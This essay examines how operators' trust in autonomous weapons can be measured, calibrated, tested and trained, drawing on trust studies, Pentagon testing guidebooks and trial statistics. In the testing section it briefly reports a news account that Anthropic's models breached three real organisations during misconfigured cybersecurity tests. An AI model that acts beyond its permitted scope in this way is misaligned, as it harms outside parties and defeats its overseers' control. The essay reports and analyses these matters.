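Behaviour looks like better evidence than opinion, and researchers can record it without interrupting anyone. They count how often people accept a machine's advice, override it or switch the machine off. However, people's behaviour often doesn't match what they say.

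In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) compared TOAST scores with behaviour. They asked 294 people online to sort boxes of bullets and empty cartridge cases, either by hand or by leaving the work to a program called Helper. Helper was right 90% of the time for some people and 60% for others. In the last part of the experiment, people had to decide for four boxes at once, and each error lost them between 1 and 100 points. As the penalty rose, more people sorted by hand. Their final TOAST scores did not correlate with their behaviour (*r* = −0.03).

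That result is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it looks. The study measured behaviour by how sharply each person switched to sorting by hand as the penalty increased. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never used it would both score zero, because neither changed. Even if TOAST distinguished those two people very well, the correlation would not show it.

Other studies give clearer examples of people relying on what they distrust. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated an unhelpful assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little confidence in AI but used it heavily. One said that AI was the only option for a student stuck at two in the morning.

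In some studies, trust and behaviour appear to be correlated. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI that helps people check facts, found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between trusting the AI and following its recommendations. But within each of the three groups, which saw different explanations, the correlation was negative, though in one group this could easily have been due to chance. If both results are right, the overall correlation must come from differences between the groups, and higher trust within a group did not predict who would follow the AI.

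An operator's behaviour alone does not show why he acted. He may accept a nomination because he trusts the software, because he is exhausted, because he has only four seconds to decide or because his officer expects it. Lee and See list workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill among the influences on reliance. Overrides are just as ambiguous, since an operator may reject good advice simply to show that he is in charge. A questionnaire can help to separate these causes, but only a record of which nominations were correct can show whether he relied on the machine at the right times. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a guide to testing such systems during development, describes its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

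### Subtracting trustworthiness from trust

Some researchers try to measure calibration directly. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates both quantities while someone is using it and displays the difference:

gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

Both estimates run from 0 to 1. If the gap between them is larger than a set threshold, it counts as overtrust when positive and undertrust when negative. Fifteen people used the chatbot for legal, financial or hiring tasks, in 144 recorded steps, while a hidden observer inserted flaws and corrections. The system calculated the chatbot's trustworthiness from the observer's judgements of those changes, not by measuring the quality of its answers.

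In a study by Ding and colleagues, every session began in undertrust before anyone had used the chatbot. The researchers set the machine's starting value at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general benchmark, and people's starting value at 0.658, the average from their answers to a questionnaire. The gap of −0.267 shows only that a test score and an average of opinions are on different scales. An army would face the same problem if it subtracted a drone's hit rate from its crew's questionnaire answers.

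The estimate of human trust also mixes attitude with behaviour. About 85% of its weight came from whether people accepted the chatbot's answers, and the rest came from their ratings. Someone who accepted answers without believing them, as people did with the unhelpful assistant, would therefore appear to trust the chatbot.

A larger problem is that the gap does not show which estimate is wrong. Suppose a drone's testers put its trustworthiness at 0.9, but the true figure in this winter's conditions is 0.6. An operator who has seen it fail in the snow trusts it at 0.6. The display would show a gap of −0.3 and report undertrust, although his trust is correct. When Ding and colleagues' chatbot detected undertrust, it told users that the system generally performs well and that they could rely on it. The same message on a weapon would encourage this operator, the best-informed person in the unit,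 to overtrust it.

Even when the gap correctly reveals overtrust, the overtrust is hard to reduce. On 26 steps where the chatbot detected overtrust and only showed a warning to check its output, the estimate of human trust stayed the same on 21. Correcting the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap all six times, but by raising the chatbot's score, and people's trust also rose three of those times. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no action suited to reducing excessive trust. Their sample is too small to say much about people in general, and the observer chose when to intervene. But the problem would be worse for a weapon in the field, because engineers may need weeks to correct a fault, and until then the only remedy is for the crew to become more cautious.

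All these methods need a true figure for comparison. In Porter and Fealing's experiment, the figure was known because they had programmed Helper to be right 90% or 60% of the time, but testers can only estimate a weapon's reliability in battle. Operators also need feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people who received no feedback did not adjust their reliance to the quality of the advice, though their ratings still partly reflected it. Operators whose drones fly without a video link may be in a similar position.

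### Whether calibration is the right goal

Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have applied calibration far beyond the problems it suits. They imagine a hiker who comes to a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. Her software recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She takes it, but it has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips and injures her head. Her trust in the software was well founded, but knowing that is little help in judging whether she made a good decision. She could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

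Benk and Sokol use decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, people know or can find out the possible situations and their consequences. In a large world, people may not know what could happen, what their options are or even exactly what they want. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes sense only in a small world, because it requires a correct answer to compare with the machine's, a fixed standard of trustworthiness and a settled question. Trusting an AI's advice is a way of managing uncertainty by delegating the choice. People can instead follow a rule or proceed in small steps, and a study that measures only whether they trusted the AI leaves out these alternatives.

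The argument is about AI that advises people, whereas an autonomous weapon acts. But a commander who deploys one also delegates, and more completely than the hiker, who could still have chosen the other path. How far the argument applies to the commander depends on the weapon's task.

A ship's gun that defends against missiles in open sea works in close to a small world. An approaching object either is a missile or is not, the crew usually finds out soon afterwards, and nobody disputes that they should shoot missiles down. Only part of the problem is like this for a drone searching a town. Whether an object is a propane tank has a correct answer, but there is no reference answer for whether destroying it would justify the expected harm to civilians. The drone may also become less trustworthy as soon as the enemy learns to fool its camera. Even well-calibrated trust may address the wrong question.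 If the software of the drone sent to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had recognised every propane tank perfectly, it would have deserved complete trust for that task, but the attack would have been no more lawful.

A commander still has to decide whether to send the drone, and for that he needs some estimate of what it will do. Benk and Sokol argue that a mathematical definition of calibration, with explicit values for each outcome, works only once someone has settled what the options and values are. That is fair, but military planners do have to settle some of these things before an attack, because the law requires them to weigh the harm they expect.

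Benk and Sokol also criticise experimenters for turning large-world problems into artificial small ones so that they can measure trust. A commander can make a weapon's world smaller in practice, for example by restricting it to a stretch of sea without civilian ships for twenty minutes. Calibrated trust is then meaningful for as long as those limits hold. In a town, an accurate estimate of how well a drone recognises vehicles is still useful, but it is only one of the things he needs to know. Benk and Sokol would probably accept this, since they object only to calibration as an all-purpose goal and do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

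### When the weapon cannot be recalled

The most widely used definition of trust that Lee and See quote is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" it, so people can trust something they are unable to stop. Calibration, however, is useful only if it can change what someone does. For example, an operator may learn three minutes after launch that snow has reached the target area and lower his trust by the right amount, but this does not make the people beneath the drone any safer if he cannot call it back.

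Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, imagines an operator supervising an unmanned ground vehicle as it tries to escape a pursuer. The operator can act on his trust by approving or rejecting the vehicle's plan at the start, or by adjusting its instructions as new information arrives. The vehicle can help him by reporting its chance of success or warning him when the mission is not going as expected. If a drone loses its radio link, its operator can't adjust its instructions or receive its warnings, so he can act on his trust only through the decision at the start.

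Operator B cannot use his skill at judging nominations with such a weapon, because it does not submit them to him, but he can still choose which missions to launch. Suppose that the drone from the earlier example, which identifies 95% of targets correctly in clear weather and 65% in snow, could fly five missions in each condition and attack ten objects per mission. If he launches all ten missions, he can expect 80 correct attacks and 20 errors. If he launches only in clear weather, he can expect 47 or 48 correct attacks and two or three errors. He gives up about 32 correct attacks to avoid about 17 wrong ones. To make this choice, he only needs to know how the weather affects the drone and does not have to predict which objects it will attack.

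This works less well if the weather can change after launch. If the sky is clear when the drone takes off but there is a 30% chance of snow when it attacks, its expected accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 65% = 86%. An operator who could recall the drone as soon as snow began could count on about 95% for the attacks it made. The ability to recall a weapon therefore affects how much trust it deserves, even if its software and camera are the same. Without that ability, the operator has to account for all the conditions the drone might meet during the flight.

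In Porter and Fealing's experiment, trust in the Helper, a program that was right 90% of the time, held steady while people decided about one box at a time, but fell significantly once they had to commit four boxes at once. The penalties for errors began to vary at the same point, so it is unclear which change caused the fall. People may also have noticed errors more, since a program with that accuracy makes at least one mistake in about 34% of groups of four (1 − 0.9⁴).

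The ability to intervene helps only if operators use it. Razin and Alexander report that the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had time to examine the tracks, and could have halted the engagements or destroyed the interceptors in flight. They did neither, because they had been trained to trust the system rather than question it when it reported something unusual.

When nobody can recall a weapon after launch, the operator's judgement matters beforehand, while he can still refuse to send it or tighten its limits. If he learns what happened, he can use that knowledge in deciding on the next launch. To decide well, he needs to know in advance that snow lowers the drone's accuracy from 95% to 65%, which requires someone to have flown it in snow.

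## What testing can tell operators about a weapon's capabilities

An operator can learn that snow lowers a drone's accuracy only if someone has flown it in snow, recorded what it attacked and passed on the figures. Soldiers also depend on other people's tests of their rifles, but a rifle behaves much the same after a thousand rounds as after a hundred. Testers of a weapon that chooses its own targets have many more situations to cover, and a software change can outdate their findings.

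### From a list of conditions to a weapon in service

Testers start from the conditions of use because they cannot judge whether a weapon passed without knowing what it was supposed to do and where. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns test teams that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. The requirement "attack enemy vehicles" is too broad to test until it specifies which vehicles and what conditions, such as "tracked vehicles on open roads, in daylight, in no more than light snow."

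Units also use weapons in ways nobody planned. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Those crews could watch each attempt and adjust, but a unit that sends an autonomous drone on a new kind of mission may not notice that the drone is operating outside the conditions it was tested in until something goes wrong.

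Simulation usually comes next. It is cheap and safe, and it lets testers look for likely failures before they pay for flights. Pentagon policy requires officials to validate each simulation and accredit it for a specific use. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that test plans state how far testers will rely on simulation and how they will validate it (CNAS, 2024).

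Testers validate a simulation by comparing its predictions with the results of live trials. Suppose a simulation predicts that a drone will identify 65% of targets correctly in snow, and in live flights the drone correctly identifies 39 out of 60, which is also 65%. With only 60 attempts, the true figure could still plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 77%. Testers can also make this comparison only for conditions they can recreate, which exclude much of what an enemy will do, because enemies hide their plans and try to mislead anyone who studies them.

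Live trials expose the actual weapon to real conditions such as mud and glare. The US Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires two kinds of realistic testing. Engineers use developmental testing to find faults while they can still fix them, and operational testing shows whether troops can use the finished weapon in conditions like those of war.

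Testers have a team play the enemy and try to jam the weapon or deceive its sensors. A successful attack reveals a weakness, and the testers cannot treat it as a rare event because a real enemy would repeat it. If every attack fails, the testers know only that this team found no weakness in the time it had.

Testing continues after the weapon enters service. *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (Davidovic and Regan, 2023) argues that states have a moral duty to test AI-enabled weapons from "cradle to grave". The directive requires the service that owns a weapon to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. Such monitoring is difficult with a drone that flies without a data link and destroys itself, because the unit that launched it may never find out what it hit.

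### How many trials it takes

Suppose an army wants evidence that a drone attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, there have to be enough trials that a drone failing exactly 1 time in 1,000 would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

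0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The testers therefore need 2,995 trials without a single failure. Other limits work in the same way.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

To show with 95% confidence that a drone fails no more than 1 time in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials is three divided by the permitted failure rate. If the testers want to allow one failure, they have to plan for about 4,740 trials. Even a drone that fails 1 time in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure.

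If every trial used up a $50,000 munition, 2,995 trials would cost about $150 million. Testers can save most of that by breaking off the attack before impact, or by flying the drone's camera and software on another aircraft. They can also simulate trials, but then the results are only as reliable as the simulation.

Operators also need to know whether the error rate is per encounter or per flight. A drone that makes a mistake in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with vehicles, and passes 200 vehicles on each flight, will make at least one mistake on about 18% of its flights. A commander who thought "1 in 1,000" meant flights would badly underestimate the danger.

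The result holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose 150 of the 2,995 trials took place in snow, and the drone passed them all. On their own, those 150 trials show only that its failure rate in snow is below about 2%, which is twenty times the limit. The overall figure applies to a war with the same share of snow as the trials, but not to a unit that fights in snow all winter. If none of the trials took place at night, the testers have no estimate of the failure rate at night.

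The trials also have to be independent. A hundred flights past the same parked lorry in the same light provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence than a hundred.

### Why learned software is harder to test

Many older weapons follow rules that programmers wrote by hand. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, contrasts two of these, the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defence system, with software that learns from examples. It argues that engineers can in principle trace why a rule-based system acted as it did, whereas nobody can reliably predict how a learned system will behave outside the conditions it was trained in. The difference is real, but large, complex programs can be nearly impossible to analyse thoroughly even if they do not learn, as the Pentagon acknowledges in its guidebook on autonomous systems.

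The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can change the output, and the models are often opaque. A model that recognises objects in images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, most of which have no obvious meaning to an engineer.

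If an engine starts at −20°C and at 0°C, testers can reasonably assume that it will start at −10°C without testing it there, because they understand the physics. They have no comparable theory for a learned component, so they cannot safely assume that it will work in conditions between those they tested. A drone might recognise a lorry in bright sun and in deep shade but miss it when a shadow falls across the bonnet.

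Testing cannot cover every situation. The Pentagon estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and other factors could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. A simulator that ran 1,000 situations a second would take about 12 days to get through a billion, and nearly 32 years to get through a trillion. More computers would shorten that time, but they would still run only the situations that someone had thought to describe.

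Frequent software updates also limit how many trials each version can get. According to *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, armed forces can now reprogram weapons in hours, days or weeks, and in 2024 the US Navy updated Aegis combat software at sea. A team running 20 trials a day would need 150 days to complete 2,995 trials. If the software changed every two weeks, the team would complete only 280 trials on each version. Even if none failed, the team could show only that the failure rate was below about 1.1%, more than ten times the limit the army wanted.

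Some earlier test results may still apply after an update. If engineers change how a drone plans its route but leave its target recognition alone, earlier trials of the recognition remain valid, provided that the two parts are properly separate. The Pentagon recommends isolating critical code from the rest partly for this reason. But retraining a learned component may alter parameters throughout it, so testers cannot identify a part that stayed the same. They can run old images through the new version and compare its outputs with the earlier ones. This detects when a drone no longer recognises a fuel lorry, but not new mistakes about vehicles that are missing from the old images.

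The directive requires testers to check after each change that critical safety features have not degraded, and a large enough change may mean repeating the operational test of the whole weapon. It also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI-enabled weapon on new data. Both requirements are reasonable, but they can conflict. A unit whose drones have stopped recognising enemy vehicles because they were repainted will want the new software before the retest has finished.

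Some software could change without an update, by learning in use. The Pentagon gives the example of a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. This habit might be harmless in a forest but not on a ploughed field. Such systems are not yet widespread, but for any that do enter service, test results describe the system only as it was when tested.

Test evidence goes out of date even faster for AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps, choose their own tools and remember what they have done. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and found that established methods rest on eight assumptions that such agents weaken. One is that evidence stays current, but an agent that stores memories may behave differently after a week even though nobody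 has updated it. Tests can then meet every formal requirement without showing how the agent will behave in service.

Richard and colleagues write about software that advises commanders, and they exclude simpler learned systems, such as those that recognise a vehicle in a drone's camera image. The problem of stale evidence would therefore apply to a weapon only if an AI agent planned its attacks. Testers also have to keep a weapon from acting outside the test range while they measure what it can do. Richard and colleagues note that leading AI companies disclosed failures in their own testing programmes in July 2026. Anadolu Agency reported that in one of these, Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the testers had set up wrongly.

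### What the Pentagon's guidebooks ask for

The two guidebooks, from February and September 2025, advise test teams, while the directive sets the binding rules. The Pentagon softened one of those rules when it revised the directive in 2023. Scharre (2023), in a commentary on the new text, points out that testing and training no longer have to "ensure" that a weapon functions as intended, but only to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The new wording is more realistic, since no number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will perform in combat, but someone still has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

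Both guidebooks recommend that testers get involved during a system's design and keep testing throughout its life. The February guidebook lists calibrated trust and human-machine teamwork among the areas where testing will be critical. According to the September guidebook, a trustworthy system must perform well, be safe and secure, let people understand and control it, and report problems it cannot handle.

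The Pentagon wants testers to say when a system works, when it does not and when they are uncertain. This is close to what an operator needs for calibrated trust. For the drone that does badly in snow, such a report might look like this:

| Weather | Live trials | Targets wrongly identified | Plausible true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 30 | 3% to 7% |
| Snow | 60 | 21 | 23% to 48% |
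| Fog | 0 | – | Unknown |

Pooling all 660 trials would give an error rate of about 8%, which is too high for clear weather and far too low for snow. The last row may be the most useful, because an operator who sees it knows that the drone's good record is no evidence of how it performs in fog. An operator who has only heard that the drone "passed its tests" will probably assume that it was tested in fog.

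An operator may not believe the table. The Pentagon says that testers can sometimes measure people's trust, but it leaves military leaders to manage differences in experience and personality through education and training. In 2023 it set up a centre to develop ways of measuring calibrated trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* reports that an Army laboratory took on writing standards for AI-enabled armaments as part of that work.

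The September guidebook identifies several gaps in testing. Current measures of how people and autonomous systems work together often rely on test cases that were not designed for that kind of partnership. The Pentagon has five ethical principles for AI, including reliability and governability, but no established standards for testing whether an autonomous system meets them. Manufacturers may also withhold important data from government testers as proprietary.

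In one of the guidebook's examples, commanders badly want an autonomous system for an operation that is about to begin. The system hasn't been tested in some of the expected conditions and has behaved in unintended ways several times, but using it at once might save lives. The guidebook asks whether anyone can ethically use it, and says only that the answer may be unclear. Better testing would reduce that uncertainty, but only if there were time for it before the operation.

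### Recent failures and a smaller testing office

Armed forces rarely publish details of test failures, so outsiders mostly learn of them from the press. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before, and that another had run into its side and gone over its deck. Reuters' sources blamed this and other incidents on a mixture of software failures and human error. The collision shows that machines can fail at relatively simple tasks, such as stopping for an obstacle, and that trials with other moving craft nearby can expose such failures. Trials are meant to find these faults, so a programme that reports none may not be testing thoroughly. The boats were not choosing targets, so the collision is not evidence of how well software can tell a warship from a trawler.

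The services run their own operational tests, and the Pentagon office that oversees them has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered this office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to cut its civilian staff to 30. Sources differ on how many posts it had before. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126, of which 106 were filled. Tables in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026.

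The number of weapons programmes on the office's list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some were removed because they had finished testing or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, rather than because of the staff cuts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But the number of staff fell faster. On GAO's figures, the office had about three programmes for every civilian post before the cuts and nearly six immediately afterwards.

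Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Breaking Defense mentions a gap in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming. This gap matters for autonomous drones, which armies want largely to get round jamming. Staff also worried that the services might use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests.

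Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of good weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said that the quality of the office's second opinions might suffer but that safety might not. GAO's review covers staffing and oversight and does not identify any autonomous weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. The concern is mainly about future effects, since the directive puts the office in charge of collecting data and retesting changed weapons after their first operational test. Its director is also among the officials who advise the senior review of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

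In a separate review, GAO found that the policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely left out practices from the guidebooks, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting feedback from users as the design develops. A test team can therefore follow these policies and still produce much less evidence than the guidebooks recommend.

### Fielding limited functions first

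An army could instead put a weapon into service with few functions and add others as evidence accumulates. Suppose a brigade's drones at first only propose targets, and a person must approve every strike. If 30 drones each proposed 10 targets a day, the brigade would have a record of 3,000 proposals in ten days, all made in the ground and light conditions of its own sector. If the record was good, the brigade might let the drones attack armoured vehicles without approval, for 20 minutes at a time, in an area where reconnaissance had found no civilians. Later it might add night attacks or another area, but only after testing each separately.

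The Navy has also tested a much simpler autonomous function. Missiles on test ranges carry devices that can destroy them if they stray. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a version that decides by itself when to do this, using satellite positions and rules people load beforehand. In September 2025, the Navy's team mounted it on a crewed NASA aircraft, which deliberately crossed virtual boundaries. The device sent the termination signal when it should have, including when the team simulated a loss of satellite navigation, and switched itself off after passing a set point. The flight cost less than half as much as similar tests using traditional methods.

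This is a sensible start because the function is narrow, its rules are explicit and the team recovered the aircraft. However, Agte and colleagues were reporting largely on their own project, and one successful flight cannot establish a low failure rate. A device like this could keep an armed drone inside its area even if nobody fully trusted the drone's target recognition. But under the same rules, it would also destroy the drone after a prolonged loss of satellite navigation, which is common where the enemy is jamming. A brigade in eastern Ukraine might lose most of its drones that way and would be tempted to disable the device.

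The record from the first stage also has gaps. A proposal counts as correct if the person approved it, but he may be looking at the same blurred image as the software and make the same mistake. The record also omits vehicles that the drone failed to notice. Once the drones begin to attack without approval, the enemy will adapt, so the earlier record may no longer apply.

Commanders may also widen a drone's role because they are short of other weapons, even though the evidence has not changed. Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires and making someone responsible for what remains uncertain. For the brigade, permission to attack without approval might lapse after a software update, at the first snow or after three months, until a named officer renewed it on the basis of new trials. The officer would need the authority to refuse, and refusing would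 leave the brigade without some of its drones during the trials.

An army can start with limited autonomy without becoming slower overall. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) argues that requiring mature technologies could help the Pentagon deliver weapons rapidly. A drone that only proposes targets can enter service before anyone has shown that it can safely attack on its own, and its operators can start learning where it makes mistakes while they can still stop it.

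## Training operators to know the system

Armies already teach soldiers to use weapons safely. Roff and Danks want soldiers also to learn why an autonomous weapon acts as it does, so that they can judge what it will do in a situation nobody has rehearsed. In their slides, they suggest three changes that might make this possible. An army could give the weapon a specialist handler, train it together with its whole unit, or develop and buy it in a way that lets everyone involved understand it. They add that an army may need all three. The British training card *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?* attributes a different list to them, which is better training, transparent design and continuous evaluation. That list is easier for a ministry to adopt, but it leaves out the handler and the unit's training with the weapon.

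### A handler, as with military dogs

A military dog works with a handler who has trained with it for months. He learns how it behaves when it has found explosives and when it is only tired, and what distracts it. The rest of the patrol relies on his reading of the dog. A drone's handler would similarly learn how the drone behaves just before it loses a target, how seriously to take its warnings, and which weather or streets to keep it out of. In *The Robot Dogs of War*, Baker (2021) also considers working dogs a more useful comparison for autonomous weapons than science-fiction robots.

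The comparison with dog handlers is attractive because a handler can have well-founded trust in a dog that does not share his beliefs and cannot explain itself. But a dog is one animal with a fairly stable character, and it may work with the same person for years. A loitering munition destroys itself in its first successful attack, and its replacement is one of thousands of copies that a software update may change overnight. A dog also reveals a lot unintentionally through its posture, whereas a drone's operator sees only what its designers chose to display.

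Drones with the same software and camera share most of their weaknesses, so their handlers can pool what they learn, whereas what a handler learns about one dog is of limited use with another. If 40 handlers each record 50 engagements, the army has 2,000 records, which should include about ten cases of a fault that occurs once in 200 engagements. It would therefore make more sense to train people on a software version than on an individual drone, much as mechanics specialise in a type of engine, and to give them a shared logbook. The logbook would have gaps, though, where drones had flown without a data link.

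Training a handler takes months of a soldier's time. If he is killed or goes on leave, the unit is left without the person who understood the weapon. His comrades may also never get to know the weapon themselves, because they only have to trust him.

### Training with the whole unit

Roff and Danks suggest that a weapon could train with its unit at boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The soldiers who will walk in front of it would then learn how it moves, how it reacts when someone runs across its path, and how to avoid looking like a target.

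Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, describe a field study there that shows how such training can turn out. Researchers brought Spot, a robot dog, to summer exercises with 357 cadets, about three quarters of whom had never used a robot in training. The researchers had only a couple of minutes to explain Spot, and platoons were free to ignore it. In a raid on some buildings, some platoons abandoned Spot, but many eventually sent it ahead to scout and clear rooms. Most cadets in the raid did not trust it enough to use it until near the end. In an attack that began with a long march through thick woods, some cadets started out enthusiastic but gave up on Spot after a few bad experiences, because it was noisy, slower than they were and clumsy on rough ground.

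The cadets may have judged Spot correctly in the attack as well as in the raid, because Spot was better at scouting buildings than at crossing thickets. To find out, the researchers would have had to measure how well Spot did each job.

Spot was also steered by a researcher with a remote control, who made it appear to respond autonomously to the cadets' spoken orders. This made the exercise safer and more consistent, but whatever the cadets learned about Spot's judgement was really about the researcher's. An army would have the same problem if it trained soldiers with a simulator whose software differed from the weapon's.

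Missions on an empty range also can't show soldiers how the weapon behaves around civilians. Instructors could use dummies, or fly the drone's camera and software over a busy town without a warhead and record what the weapon would have attacked. Either would take time. Five days of training for a platoon of 30 takes 150 person-days, and the platoon would have to repeat much of it as people left and the software changed.

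Familiarity can make soldiers careless too. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) describe "behavioural adaptation", in which people take more risks with technology they believe is safe. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, drove faster and closer to the car in front. A platoon that has walked beside a drone for a month without an accident may likewise start to stand closer to the drone's targets. Christianson et al. recommend teaching operators about this tendency as well as about the machine.

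### A development process people can follow

Operators can learn some of what they need to know about a system only if its engineers planned for it. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a soldier driving one truck in a partly driverless convoy. She needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. She can ask it only if the engineers built it to answer "what if" questions in language she understands. They would have had to include this in the original requirements, since an instructor can't add it afterwards.

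Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a "model card" before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card would list the tests performed, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. The group regards brittleness and opacity as design problems rather than operator problems, and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. I think this is a fair warning against expecting too much from training, which cannot, for example, enable an operator to recall a drone that has no radio link. But operators still need training to recognise the failures listed on the card, or the list will not help them.

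Under Roff and Danks's proposal, operators would learn the compromises behind the weapon, such as why its engineers chose a cheaper camera and what the drone cannot see as a result. They would be involved much earlier than in AutoPractices, a toolkit of practices for military AI that lists education and training as the fifth of nine stages in a system's life, after procurement and testing. Involving them this early would slow down contracts and take soldiers away from their units, and some would have moved to other jobs by the time the weapon arrived. Manufacturers would also have to disclose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

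A realistic aim of training is for everyone to know the weapon's priorities, how its makers tested it and where it is known to fail. They can't be expected to understand learned software fully, since even its engineers cannot say what most of its parameters do.

### The first days of a course

A course for drone operators could begin with how the drone senses and decides. Trainees would look at images from its camera and learn its target profile and which aim takes priority when two conflict. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, survey the kinds of information that help people judge a machine's advice. One kind is how much an input would have to change to alter the output. An instructor might show two photographs of the same lorry, one with a tarpaulin over the back, and explain that the drone would attack only the uncovered lorry.

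The experts surveyed for *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) said that understanding an agent's decision logic and how developers had trained it would make it more credible, and that surprising actions would make it less so. Their answers are evidence about what would make them trust an agent, but they don't show whether this knowledge would help them judge the agent more accurately.

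Trainees would next study the drone's test results for different conditions and practise predicting its performance. Before each recorded flight, a trainee would say how likely the drone was to identify the target correctly. The instructor would then score the forecast:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the drone was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a lower score is better. If the drone identifies 95% of targets correctly in clear weather and 65% in snow, and half the flights are in snow, a trainee who always forecasts 80% will average 0.16. One who forecasts 95% in clear weather and 65% in snow will average about 0.14. The difference is small because chance affects individual flights so much. An instructor would need roughly 100 flights to distinguish the two trainees with reasonable confidence, which is practical with recordings.

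### Why instructors have to inject failures

Trainees would then operate the drone themselves, on a range or in a simulator. If the instructor simply lets it fly, most of them will never see its rarer faults. For a fault that occurs once in 200 engagements, the chance that a trainee who runs 50 engagements never sees it is

(1 − 1/200)⁵⁰ = 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

In a class of 30, about 23 trainees would therefore finish the course without seeing the fault. A trainee would need 598 engagements to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the drone had ten different faults, each as rare as this one, a trainee could expect to see only about two of them in 50 runs. Yet a brigade that carried out 4,000 engagements in a year could expect each fault about 20 times.

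Uneventful training can also do harm, because trust changes even when nothing goes wrong. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines such changes during normal autonomous flights. A trainee who has watched 50 perfect engagements will probably feel more confident, but a drone that fails on average once in 20 engagements would still have about an 8% chance of completing 50 without a failure.

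Instructors therefore have to cause failures deliberately. They might feed glare into the camera image, falsify the drone's position, or park a decoy beside the target. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this kind of training with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with help from a fault-diagnosis program. Exposing people to the program's rare failures during training made them check its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but did not completely prevent them from following wrong advice. The experiment was small and did not involve weapons, but it measured checking directly instead of asking people how much they trusted the program.

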